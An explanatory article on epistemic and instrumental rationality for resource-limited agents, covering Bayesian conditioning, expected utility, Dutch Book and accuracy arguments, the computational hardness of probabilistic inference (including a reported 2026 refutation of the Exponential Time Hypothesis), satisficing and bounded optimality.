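# Epistemic and Instrumental Rationality in Agents with Limited Resources

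## What do epistemic and instrumental rationality ask of an agent?

Philosophers commonly distinguish two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality is believing things to the degree that one's evidence supports them. Instrumental rationality is choosing means that serve one's goals, given what one believes. A doctor who makes the diagnosis that the scan supports is epistemically rational. If she then picks the treatment most likely to bring about what her patient wants, she is instrumentally rational as well. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use the same distinction, and much of their theory starts from an ideal agent that is perfectly rational in both ways. People, animals and computer programs have limited time, memory, information and computing power, and they fall short of that ideal.

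The definitions are close to those of the philosopher Thomas Kelly, which the course handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) reproduces. For Kelly, instrumental rationality is what one displays "in taking the means to one's ends", and epistemic rationality is following one's evidence. (Whether following the evidence is itself just a means to an end is disputed, as discussed later.) An agent can have either without the other. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. If he goes on buying cigarettes, his choice of means is irrational even if his beliefs about tobacco are faultless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives an example that can illustrate the reverse. A woman who wants a gin and tonic mixes tonic with petrol from a bottle she believes contains gin. If the liquid reeks of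 petrol, her belief is irrational, but her act still fits her goal and that belief.

Neither definition includes a test of the goals themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that normative decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, also leaves aside which values are appropriate and concerns only how an agent's attitudes fit together. The theory's ideal agent could have almost any goal, including a mad one. Some philosophers want more than this from practical reason.

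### Credences and evidence

We hold most beliefs with partial confidence. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so someone who is 30% confident of rain has a credence of 0.3 in rain. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. In the simplest case, there is a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. Coherence then requires that the credences in these possibilities are never negative and add up to 1, and that the credence in a broader claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true.

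Suppose someone is about to leave the house and has not yet looked outside. Her credence in rain is 0.3, and she thinks the sky is dark before nine in ten rainy days and two in ten dry days. Her credences in the four combinations of sky and weather are then as follows:

| | Dark sky | Clear sky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| No rain | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

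Now she opens the curtains and sees a dark sky. The standard rule for taking in evidence is conditioning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks into steps. She drops to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, here the whole clear-sky column. She then scales up what remains by a common factor until it sums to 1, which here means dividing by 0.41. Her credence in rain becomes 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. Had the sky been clear, it would have fallen to 0.03/0.59, about 0.05. The common factor matters because the evidence is equally true in both of the surviving possibilities and so gives her no reason to change the ratio between them. Bayes' theorem puts the same calculation in one line:

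p(rain | dark) = p(dark | rain) × p(rain) / p(dark) = 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

Conditioning determines how an agent should revise a credence of, say, 0.3, but not whether 0.3 was a sensible place to start. This is the problem of the priors, where a prior is a credence held before the evidence comes in. Suppose someone has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Depending on which coherent prior she started with, this evidence could make her more or less confident that the next raven will be black. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent starting point. Objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as spreading one's credence evenly over certain possibilities unless one has a reason not to. At least on the objective view, then, coherence is a weaker demand than believing what the evidence supports. A perfectly coherent person can also have very inaccurate beliefs about the world.

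### From credences to acts

Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs 1, in some unit of inconvenience, whether or not it rains. Getting wet costs 10. Leaving the umbrella at home on a dry day costs nothing. The right act depends on the weather, which the agent does not know, and so she needs a way to rank acts under uncertainty. The usual one is expected utility, the value of an act's possible outcomes averaged with their probabilities as weights. In the notation of Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, with s for a state of the world, a for an act and u for the value of doing a in s:

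EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(s, a), summed over all states s

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of −1 to carrying an umbrella, whether or not it rains, and −10 to being caught in the rain without one. If her credence in rain is p, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of −10p, so she should carry it whenever p is above 0.1. At a credence of 0.3, for example, leaving it has an expected utility of −3, compared with −1 for carrying it. The threshold is the disutility of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

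The sizes of these numbers matter, not only their order. If getting wet lowered her utility by 2 instead of 10, she would still rank the outcomes the same way (dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, then wet), but the threshold would rise to 0.5, and at a probability of 0.3 she should leave the umbrella at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a similar pair of umbrella cases, in which changing the utilities reverses the advice even though the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes only the unit or the zero point and leaves every comparison between acts as it was.

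One argument for maximising expected utility starts from preferences. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed axioms for preferences among gambles whose probabilities the agent knows. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* has three. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, and her rankings are never circular. Second, if she prefers gamble A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Third, if she prefers A to B, mixing the same other gamble into both in the same proportion doesn't change that preference. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all three axioms chooses as if she were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Such preferences are also called coherent, but this is a different property from the coherence of credences. The axioms are contested, especially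 the third, because people's actual choices often violate it.

### Two arguments for coherent credences

The older argument for obeying the laws of probability is about betting. Assume that an agent with a credence of 0.6 in some claim A will pay up to 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if A is true. If she also has a credence of 0.6 in not-A, she will pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if A is false. Exactly one of the bets will win, so she pays 1.20, gets back 1, and loses 0.20 whether or not A is true. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy the two bets from her for 0.80 and collect 1. A set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss is called a Dutch Book, and the general theorem is that a bookmaker can build one against any credences that break the laws of probability. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, which states that, with suitable limits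 on the kinds of bet, no one can build a Dutch Book against coherent credences.

It is less clear how much this proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several ways an incoherent agent could avoid the sure loss. She can refuse to bet, or she may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her. If a bookmaker took the other side of the same bets, she would even be guaranteed a gain. The sure loss looks more like a symptom of a flaw in her credences than the flaw itself. It is also a practical harm, which is an odd basis for a rule about belief.

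In 1998, the philosopher James M. Joyce set out the accuracy argument, which does not rely on bets. It requires a measure of how far a credence is from the truth, often the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the credence and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.3 in rain scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. The score for several claims is the sum of their individual scores.

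The score has a property that makes it suitable for the job. Let an agent's credence in rain be p, and let her work out the score that she should expect from holding some credence x:

E(x) = p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

Differentiating with respect to x gives −2p(1 − x) + 2(1 − p)x, which simplifies to 2(x − p). This is zero only at x = p, and the second derivative is 2, so the point is a minimum. The agent therefore expects her current credence to be more accurate than any other. At p = 0.3, she expects a score of 0.21 from a credence of 0.3 and 0.25 from a credence of 0.5. Scores with this property are called strictly proper, and not every plausible measure is. If the score used plain distance instead of squared distance, an agent at 0.3 would expect 0.42 from her own credence and 0.30 from a credence of 0, so she would have a standing reason to claim a certainty that her evidence does not support.

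The agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A has a total inaccuracy score of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether A is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 either way, so she can know before learning anything about A that they are closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports that a similar result holds for any continuous and strictly proper measure of inaccuracy. For each incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case, while no rival to a coherent set is at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some.

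The argument requires that a claim's importance not depend on whether it is true. An agent may give some claims more weight than others, such as the constants of physics over the number of blades of grass on a lawn. But the philosopher Ben Levinstein points out that a claim's importance can depend on how the world turns out, and that a score with weights that vary in this way is not strictly proper. In the umbrella example, suppose that an error about rain counts ten times as much if it rains. The expected score becomes 10p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², and at p = 0.3 its minimum is at x = 3/3.7, or about 0.81. An agent who scored herself this way would want to be 81% confident of rain when her evidence supports 30% confidence.

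### The division of labour

The ideal agent avoids this by first forming her credences from the evidence, without considering the stakes, and then combining them with her utilities to choose an action. If she is wearing a suit that rain would ruin, and getting wet now has a disutility of 100, the threshold for carrying the umbrella falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but her credence in rain stays the same. Icard describes the underlying picture as a kind of sandwich, with perception as input, action as output, and the mind in between. Beliefs should fit the world, and actions should change the world to fit the agent's desires.

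An agent who lets the stakes influence her credences counts them twice, because her utilities already account for them. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.05 in rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.5 and carrying it has a loss of 1, so she should leave it. With the lopsided weights above, her credence would rise to about 0.34, and she would carry the umbrella for no good reason.

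The split matters a good deal for agents who, unlike the ideal one, have limited resources for thinking. In the umbrella case, every credence above 0.1 leads to the same act, so once a credence is safely above that threshold, further precision has no practical value. Suppose it rains. Someone with a credence of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.01 and someone with a credence of 0.3 has a score of 0.49, but both carried an umbrella and lost 1. People with credences of 0.09 and 0.11 have much closer scores, 0.83 and 0.79, but the first got wet and lost 10, while the second carried an umbrella and lost 1.

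That is true of this decision but not of precision in general, since someone with a different threshold could use the same forecast quite differently. Meteorologists have long used this sort of calculation to estimate the economic value of forecasts, and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, uses it to explore how the benefit of the same information varies between users. The ideal agent need not ask which decisions are coming, because she gives up nothing to get extra precision and it may turn out to be useful. An agent with limited resources may need to ask.

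### Standards, advice and limits

Hardly anyone multiplies probabilities by utilities when making everyday decisions. Expected utility can still be a standard for judging those decisions, so we need to separate three kinds of theory. A descriptive theory describes what people in fact believe and choose. A normative theory supplies the standard for judging how well they did. A prescriptive theory recommends what a particular kind of agent should do, given that standard and the agent's abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Peano's axioms define correct addition for children and adults alike, but no one would use them to teach a six-year-old, and they are a poor description of how she adds.

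In the umbrella case, the normative standard is to carry the umbrella when the credence in rain is above 0.1. A reasonable prescription for someone in a hurry is to carry it if the sky is dark. With the credences in the table, this rule always leads to the same act as the full calculation, because her credence in rain is 0.66 when the sky is dark and 0.05 when it is clear. She only has to look at the sky and needs no arithmetic. The rule would work badly in a place where it often rains from a clear sky, so the prescription, unlike the standard, depends on local facts.

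A prescription has to fit an agent's abilities, which are limited in several ways. She may have little time because her train leaves in five minutes. Her memory is finite, so she may not recall how often dark mornings have turned wet. She may lack information because the curtains are closed or the forecast is behind a paywall. Every calculation also takes computing steps, and a brain or processor can carry out only so many per second, each using some energy.

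Missing information is the only limit that the ideal agent shares with real agents. Her credences represent her uncertainty, so she can be unsure about the weather and still be perfectly rational. (Some economists' versions of the ideal also assume perfect foresight.) The formulas above leave out the other limits. The expected utility of carrying an umbrella does not include the time spent calculating it, and an agent who fully obeys the laws of probability must already know every logical consequence of her beliefs, a condition known as logical omniscience. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed treating such limits as part of the problem an agent faces, so that a slow memory would be a given fact of her situation, like the rain.

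## Why can no physical agent meet the ideal?

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage raised a problem for his own theory of probability and choice. Suppose a person has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The definition of π determines the digit, so to obey the theory fully she must bet as though she knew it. If she doesn't know it, she has to compute it, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it. (The published article misprinted this passage, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it from Savage's draft.)

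Suppose the prize for naming the digit is 10. A guess has a one in ten chance of being right, so it is worth 1 on average. Computing the digit guarantees the 10, minus the cost of the computation, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than 9. This reasoning is sensible, but it assumes a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten digits, which the theory forbids. Although these credences add up to 1, coherence also requires a credence of 1 in any claim that is true in every possibility, and the digit is the same in every possibility. If the digit is 7, a bookmaker who has computed it can pay the agent 0.10 for a bet that returns 1 if the digit is 7. The agent is then certain to lose 0.90.

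The same requirement applies to every logical consequence of an agent's beliefs, so coherence involves logical omniscience. An agent who accepts the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem that follows from them. If she knows the rules of chess, she must know whether White can force a win. Even unlimited computing power would not always be enough. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is a logical truth.

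Some theorists keep the standard and measure how far an agent falls short of it. Others look for sensible probabilities that a limited reasoner could assign to mathematical claims, a project with its own section below.

### How quickly the work grows

The umbrella example had two yes-or-no variables, rain and a dark sky, so its table had four entries. Each additional variable doubles the number of entries. With 30 variables, the table has about 1.07 billion. With 100, which is not many for a doctor considering symptoms and diseases, it has about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that read a billion entries a second would need about 40 trillion years to read them all.

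The number of preferences an agent needs grows in the same way. An agent who satisfies the axioms can rank any two options, and Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) point out in *Uncertainty and computational complexity* that ten goods make 1,024 possible bundles. A typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 goods.

Consistency is a weaker requirement than coherence, since it requires only that one's beliefs could all be true together. In 1986, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated how long it would take to check. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check 140 logically independent beliefs. Each belief could be true or false, so there are 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of truth values, about 1.4 × 10⁴². The encyclopedia mistakenly calls these pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make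 only 9,730 pairs. Checking the pairs would be easy but would miss some contradictions. For example, "my ticket is in my coat or my bag", "it isn't in my coat" and "it isn't in my bag" cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

The estimate of 20 billion years is also optimistic, because finishing in that time would require checking about 2 × 10²⁴ combinations a second. At 10¹⁸ a second, checking them all would take 44 quadrillion years.

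However, these large numbers apply only to the crudest method, which is to check every combination. A cleverer method might find a contradiction among 140 beliefs almost at once. To show that no agent can avoid the problem by using a better method, we need a limit that applies to every possible method.

### Problems that are hard for every method

Computational complexity theory studies such limits. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the case. For a case of size n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰.

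The standard example of a problem that seems intractable is 3-SAT. It consists of a list of statements and a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three things, such as "A is true, or B is false, or D is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values meets all the conditions, so it is a consistency check in a standard form. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but finding one that works may take a long time.

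P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems, and NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions are quick to check. In the early 1970s, computer scientists proved that every problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT in polynomial time, so a tractable algorithm for 3-SAT would give a tractable algorithm for every problem in NP. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in this way. No one has proved that NP-hard problems are intractable, but most computer scientists believe they are. This conjecture is written P ≠ NP. If it is true, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem either takes more than polynomial time on some cases or gets some cases wrong.

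Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. These networks avoid the giant table by storing, for each variable, only its probability given the variables that directly influence it. If 30 yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the network stores 59 numbers instead of 1.07 billion. This solves the storage problem, but the agent still has to work out how likely one variable is given what she has observed about others.

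This is hard because any 3-SAT problem with n statements can be turned into a network. Each statement becomes a fair coin that lands true or false. Each condition becomes a variable that is true when the coins satisfy it. A chain of variables then combines the conditions two at a time, so that the last variable is true only if every condition holds. The probability that this last variable is true is the share of the 2ⁿ assignments that solve the problem. An agent who could always tell whether that probability was above zero could therefore solve 3-SAT.

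With 100 statements and a single solution, the probability is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, but the difficulty doesn't come only from needing such precision. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too. Suppose a fast method could estimate any conditional probability to within some fixed error below 0.5. We could use it on the same network to estimate the probability that the first coin is true, given that the last variable is true. If the problem has a solution, an estimate of 0.5 or more means that the real probability is above zero, so some solution makes the first statement true. A lower estimate means that the real probability is below 1, so some solution makes it false. We fix the first coin accordingly and repeat for each remaining coin. After n estimates, we have a complete assignment and can quickly check whether it works. If it doesn't, the problem has no solution.

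An agent that answers 0.5 to every question about a probability is never wrong by more than 0.5. Dagum and Luby's result means that guaranteeing even a slightly smaller error is NP-hard. Kwisthout (2015) reports that finding only the most probable explanation of the evidence is also intractable to approximate in general.

### What makes inference easy

These are worst-case results. They imply that any given algorithm will fail on some networks, but most of the networks an agent encounters could still be easy.

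The best-understood reason that some networks are easy is low treewidth, which measures how close a network is to being a tree. To define it, we first link any two variables that directly influence the same third variable. We then sort the variables into overlapping groups, so that every linked pair shares a group, and arrange the groups in a tree, so that the groups containing any one variable are connected. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that keeps that group smallest. A chain has a treewidth of 1, because its groups are pairs. The usual exact method, the junction-tree algorithm, builds a table for each group and passes results between neighbouring groups. For a chain of 30 yes-or-no variables, it needs 29 tables with four entries each. At a treewidth of 10, the tables have up to 2,048 entries, which is still easy. When all 30 variables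 are linked to each other, there is only one group, and its table has 1.07 billion entries.

But low treewidth is a special property. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) cites a result about random graphs, in which links join variables at random. Once the number of links exceeds a certain multiple of the number of variables, the treewidth is almost surely proportional to the number of variables. The junction-tree method then takes exponential time on typical networks of this kind. Engineers who build networks by hand avoid this by limiting how many direct influences each variable has, but an agent who has to model the world as it is may not have that option.

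*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) argues that no algorithm can perform inference in polynomial time on arbitrary networks of high treewidth, even by exploiting some other structure. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has been neither proved nor refuted.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

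If P ≠ NP, 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time, but it doesn't follow how much more. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger hypothesis, that the time must grow exponentially with the number of statements n, at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero. Researchers used it to derive precise lower bounds on the time needed for many other problems.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm, found by an AI model, that refutes it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

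2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which refutes the hypothesis, but its ratio to n falls extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is still 0.66n when n is 2¹⁰⁰. A polynomial running time would need an exponent proportional to log n, so P versus NP remains open. Kwisthout and his co-authors had already noted that an algorithm with this kind of intermediate running time would refute the hypothesis without refuting P ≠ NP. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extends the speed-up from 3-SAT to every problem in NP, again without making any of them tractable.

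In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012) proved a version of the treewidth result that did not need the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They showed that, for yes-or-no variables, no family of networks with unbounded treewidth allows inference in time polynomial in the treewidth. They assumed that NP-hard problems stay intractable even with a different program for each input size (NP ⊄ P/poly). They also relied on a conjecture about grids inside large graphs, which Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy later proved.

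| Result | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference is intractable (Cooper) | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Approximate inference is intractable (Dagum and Luby) | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Efficient inference needs low treewidth, for variables with any number of values (Kwisthout and colleagues) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Loses its support |
| Efficient inference needs low treewidth, for yes-or-no variables (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | NP ⊄ P/poly | Stands |
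| Sharper bounds for yes-or-no variables (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lose their support |

The 2010 result may still be true, even though it has lost its support. The proof's method for turning constraint problems into networks of about the same treewidth is still valid. If a suitable hardness result for constraint problems could be derived from an assumption that survives, this method would extend it to networks.

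There are at least two candidate assumptions. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which allows the new algorithms but rules out any that reduce the exponent to a fixed lower power, such as n^0.99. They show that many of the old bounds then return with slightly smaller exponents. For n = 1,000, a bound of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would fall to about 2⁹³³, which would help an agent very little. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses a different assumption, about the difficulty of finding groups of mutually linked points in a graph, to recover several bounds that depend on treewidth.

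The new algorithms also have no practical use so far. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that, even after his improvements, Anthropic's algorithm starts to beat the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT problems only at about 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables. The observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no physical agent could write such a problem down. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expected almost no one outside his field to see immediate consequences.

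### Do real agents need to solve the hard cases?

Bossaerts and colleagues accept that brains and computers may never have to deal with worst cases, and that researchers know little about how hard everyday problems are. For several well-studied NP-hard problems, the hardest cases fall within a narrow range. But many of the real-world cases that researchers have examined turned out to be hard.

The paper also describes an experiment on the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Participants saw 10 to 12 items, each with a value and a weight, and had five minutes to find the most valuable set within a weight limit. An obvious approach is the greedy rule, which packs items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, until the next one doesn't fit. In one example with ten items and a limit of 265, the greedy rule gives a set worth 322. The best set weighs exactly 265 and is worth 375.

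The experimenters graded each case by how many items a person must choose correctly before the greedy rule can complete the best set. About 77% of participants found the solution when that number was zero, and about 7% did when it was four. People spent more effort on the harder cases and almost never used the full five minutes.

The experiment is good evidence that computational difficulty limits human choice, but weaker evidence about NP-hardness itself. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, and these problems were small. Twelve items make only 4,096 sets, which a computer can check almost instantly. The experiment does show that people fall short of the ideal on problems much smaller than those that are hard for computers.

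Defenders of expected utility theory sometimes reply that it never described anyone's calculations. It requires only that people choose as if they had maximised expected utility. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that if someone's choices always match the solutions to an intractable problem, she has solved that problem, by whatever means. I.e. an agent can't get the right answers for free by not calculating. This is convincing against the claim that people match the ideal everywhere. It doesn't rule out an agent who matches it in the cases she happens to meet, if those are easy. (The economist Modibo Camara has theorems on which preferences keep such choices tractable, discussed later.)

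But even easy problems take time, and the theory's ideal agent spends none. Computing digits of π, as in Savage's bet, is a tractable problem. Known algorithms find the nth digit in a number of steps that grows only a little faster than n. A proof that P = NP would therefore not help his bettor, who would still need time to carry out every step.

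## What could it mean to be rational within limits?

Savage's bettor should compute the digit of π only if doing so is worth the time and effort. A standard that supports this advice has to take the time and effort of thinking into account. Since the 1950s, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several such standards. These differ on what an agent should do and on whether to judge its acts, its deliberation or its whole program.

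Suppose an agent can run one of three programs to solve a problem. Program A gives an answer worth 100 after ten seconds, B gives one worth 90 after one second, and C gives one worth 60 immediately. Each second of delay reduces an answer's value by 10, which leaves A worth 0, B worth 80 and C worth 60. The ideal agent would give A's answer immediately and get the full 100, but none of the three programs can do that.

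### Satisficing

The oldest of the proposals is satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), gives the example of someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. She would of course prefer $25,000 to $16,000. But offers often come one at a time, and she has to accept or reject each one before she sees the next. (If several come on the same day, Simon's seller takes the highest. Satisficing limits how long she searches and doesn't tell her to pick the worse of two offers in front of her.)

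Simon calls the standard an aspiration level. It rises when the agent easily finds satisfactory options and falls when she doesn't, so a seller who gets no acceptable offers will lower her price. An agent can also set a separate level for each goal, such as the salary and climate of a new job, without having to convert them into a common unit.

Simon estimated that the next eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ lines of play. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he had to consider fewer than 100 of these lines in each of the two positions he tried.

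How well a satisficer does depends on her aspiration level. Suppose she tries C, B and A in that order, and learns what each answer is worth when the program finishes. With an aspiration level of 50, she takes C's answer and nets 60. With a level of 80, she rejects C's answer, takes B's and nets 80. With a level of 95, she runs all three programs, which takes eleven seconds, and nets 100 − 110 = −10.

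In simple cases we can work out the best level. Suppose that each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that getting an offer costs 0.02. At the best threshold t, an agent holding an offer of exactly t is indifferent between taking it and paying for another. A new offer x helps only if it is above t, so the expected improvement is

∫ (x − t) dx, from t to 1, = (1 − t)²/2

Setting this equal to 0.02 gives (1 − t)² = 0.04, so t = 0.8. One offer in five is above 0.8, so the agent sees five offers on average and pays 0.10 for them. The offers she accepts average 0.9, which leaves her with 0.8. A threshold of 0.6 would leave her with 0.75. At 0.95, she would have to look at 20 offers on average and would be left with only 0.575.

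In an appendix, Simon derives a similar rule for the house seller. Her lowest acceptable price each day should equal what she can expect to get if she waits. If she must sell by a certain day, she can work backwards from that day. If she gets one offer a day at no cost, again drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, she should accept anything on the last day, anything above 0.5 the day before, and anything above 0.625 the day before that.

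But this calculation requires her to know how likely every future offer is. Simon thought real sellers don't know this, and that they start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. Adjusting can work better than calculating precisely from a false assumption. If offers actually range only from 0 to 0.7, a seller with a fixed threshold of 0.8 will never sell, while one who lowers her threshold after each offer that falls short eventually will.

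Two decades later, Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) drew a more general distinction. Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Finding the cheapest diet with enough of each nutrient has one substantively rational solution, given the foods' prices and composition. Procedural rationality concerns the method of finding it. For problems where finding the best answer is infeasible, such as planning the shortest route through many cities, Simon thought a theory of rationality should be about efficient ways to find good answers. He gave no formula for which deliberation is appropriate.

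### Counting the cost of thinking

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a more exact standard. He distinguished Type I rationality, which is ordinary expected utility maximisation, from Type II rationality, which he defined in 1971 as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In the example, B is the better choice by the Type II standard.

Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that this definition is still ambiguous because it doesn't specify what the agent is choosing between. They distinguish three standards a limited agent might try to meet.

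A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been rational when it started deliberating. If A's answer is that choice, the agent may run A and net 0. Russell and Subramanian point out that a calculatively rational chess program will choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. It would lose on time under tournament rules.

A metalevel rational agent finds the best combination of computation and act for each decision. Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's Type II rationality this way, although they allow that he may have meant something broader. The agent runs B and nets 80 if choosing a program takes no time. If the comparison takes three seconds, the agent nets only 50 and would have done better to run C without comparing the programs first.

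A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best, over the situations it will meet, among all programs its hardware can run. In symbols, its program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

where V is the expected utility of running l on M, averaged over the possible environments E. If the agent will only meet problems like the one above, its program is simply B. It doesn't compare B with anything before running it.

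The best program depends on the cost of delay. With a fixed cost per second, Russell and Subramanian prove that an agent of this simple kind should run the single procedure with the highest quality minus time cost:

| Cost per second | Net value of A | Net value of B | Net value of C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 89 | 60 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 80 | 60 | B |
| 40 | −300 | 50 | 60 | C |

A calculatively rational agent could run A in all three rows. The bounded-optimal program changes from row to row, even though the problem and the right answer stay the same.

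### Why judge programs instead of acts?

Although what matters in the end is what the agent does, Russell and Subramanian optimise over programs, because programs produce both an agent's acts and its computations, and a standard for acts alone may demand something that no program can deliver. Some program always meets their standard, because a machine with finite memory has only finitely many possible programs, and at least one of them must do best. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, for example, has 2^(2²⁶) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits.

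Bounded optimality differs from metalevel rationality when problems vary. Suppose B's answer is always worth 90, but C's is worth 90 on easy problems and 30 on hard ones, and half the problems are easy. If each second of delay still subtracts 10, the best policy would be to run C on the easy problems, for 90, and B on the hard ones, for 80. This averages 85, compared with 80 for always running B. But the agent has to tell which problems are easy. If that takes 0.2 seconds, the average falls to 83 and the check is still worthwhile. If it takes a full second, the average falls to 75, and the bounded-optimal program runs B every time. That program wastes a second on each easy problem, which a metalevel rational agent would not do, but no other program available to the agent does better overall.

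Russell and Subramanian's main example is a mail-sorting machine that scans the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several neural networks for reading addresses, and the slower ones are more accurate. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, and the machine must then sort the current one using its best reading so far, or reject it if it has no reading.

An unpredictable deadline can make it worth running several programs in a row. Suppose that delay is free in the original example, but that an interruption is equally likely at any moment in the next 20 seconds. When it comes, the agent gives the best answer it has found. Running A alone is worth 50 on average, because half the time the interruption comes before A finishes. Running B alone is worth 85.5. If the agent runs C, then B, then A, it has an answer worth 60 for the first second, 90 for the next ten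 and 100 for the last nine, so the average is

(1 × 60 + 10 × 90 + 9 × 100)/20 = 93

The machine faces the same kind of problem with each letter. Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that finds the best sequence of networks, given the networks' speeds and accuracies and the probabilities of different arrival times. In a simulation with 40 networks, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network at around six letters a minute, the rate at which both performed best. The sequence needed no extra hardware, and its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

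This shows that designers can build bounded-optimal agents when the class of programs is very restricted. The designer already had the networks and only had to decide which to run and in what order. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when the class is wider.

They therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. It allows a program to fall short if a fixed increase in the machine's speed or memory would make up the difference. A program l meets the worst-case version if there are constants k and n₀ such that

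V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

Here n is the complexity of the environment, V* is the lowest value that the program gets in any environment of that complexity, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M (or with k times the memory). The same k has to work however complex the environment becomes. An average-case version compares expected values instead.

In the original example, A passes the average-case version with k = 5, because on a machine five times as fast it takes two seconds and nets 80, as much as B does on the original machine. C fails, because it already answers at once and a faster machine can't raise its value above 60. An agent that passes may still do badly on the slower machine it has to use today, and passing has little practical meaning if k is enormous.

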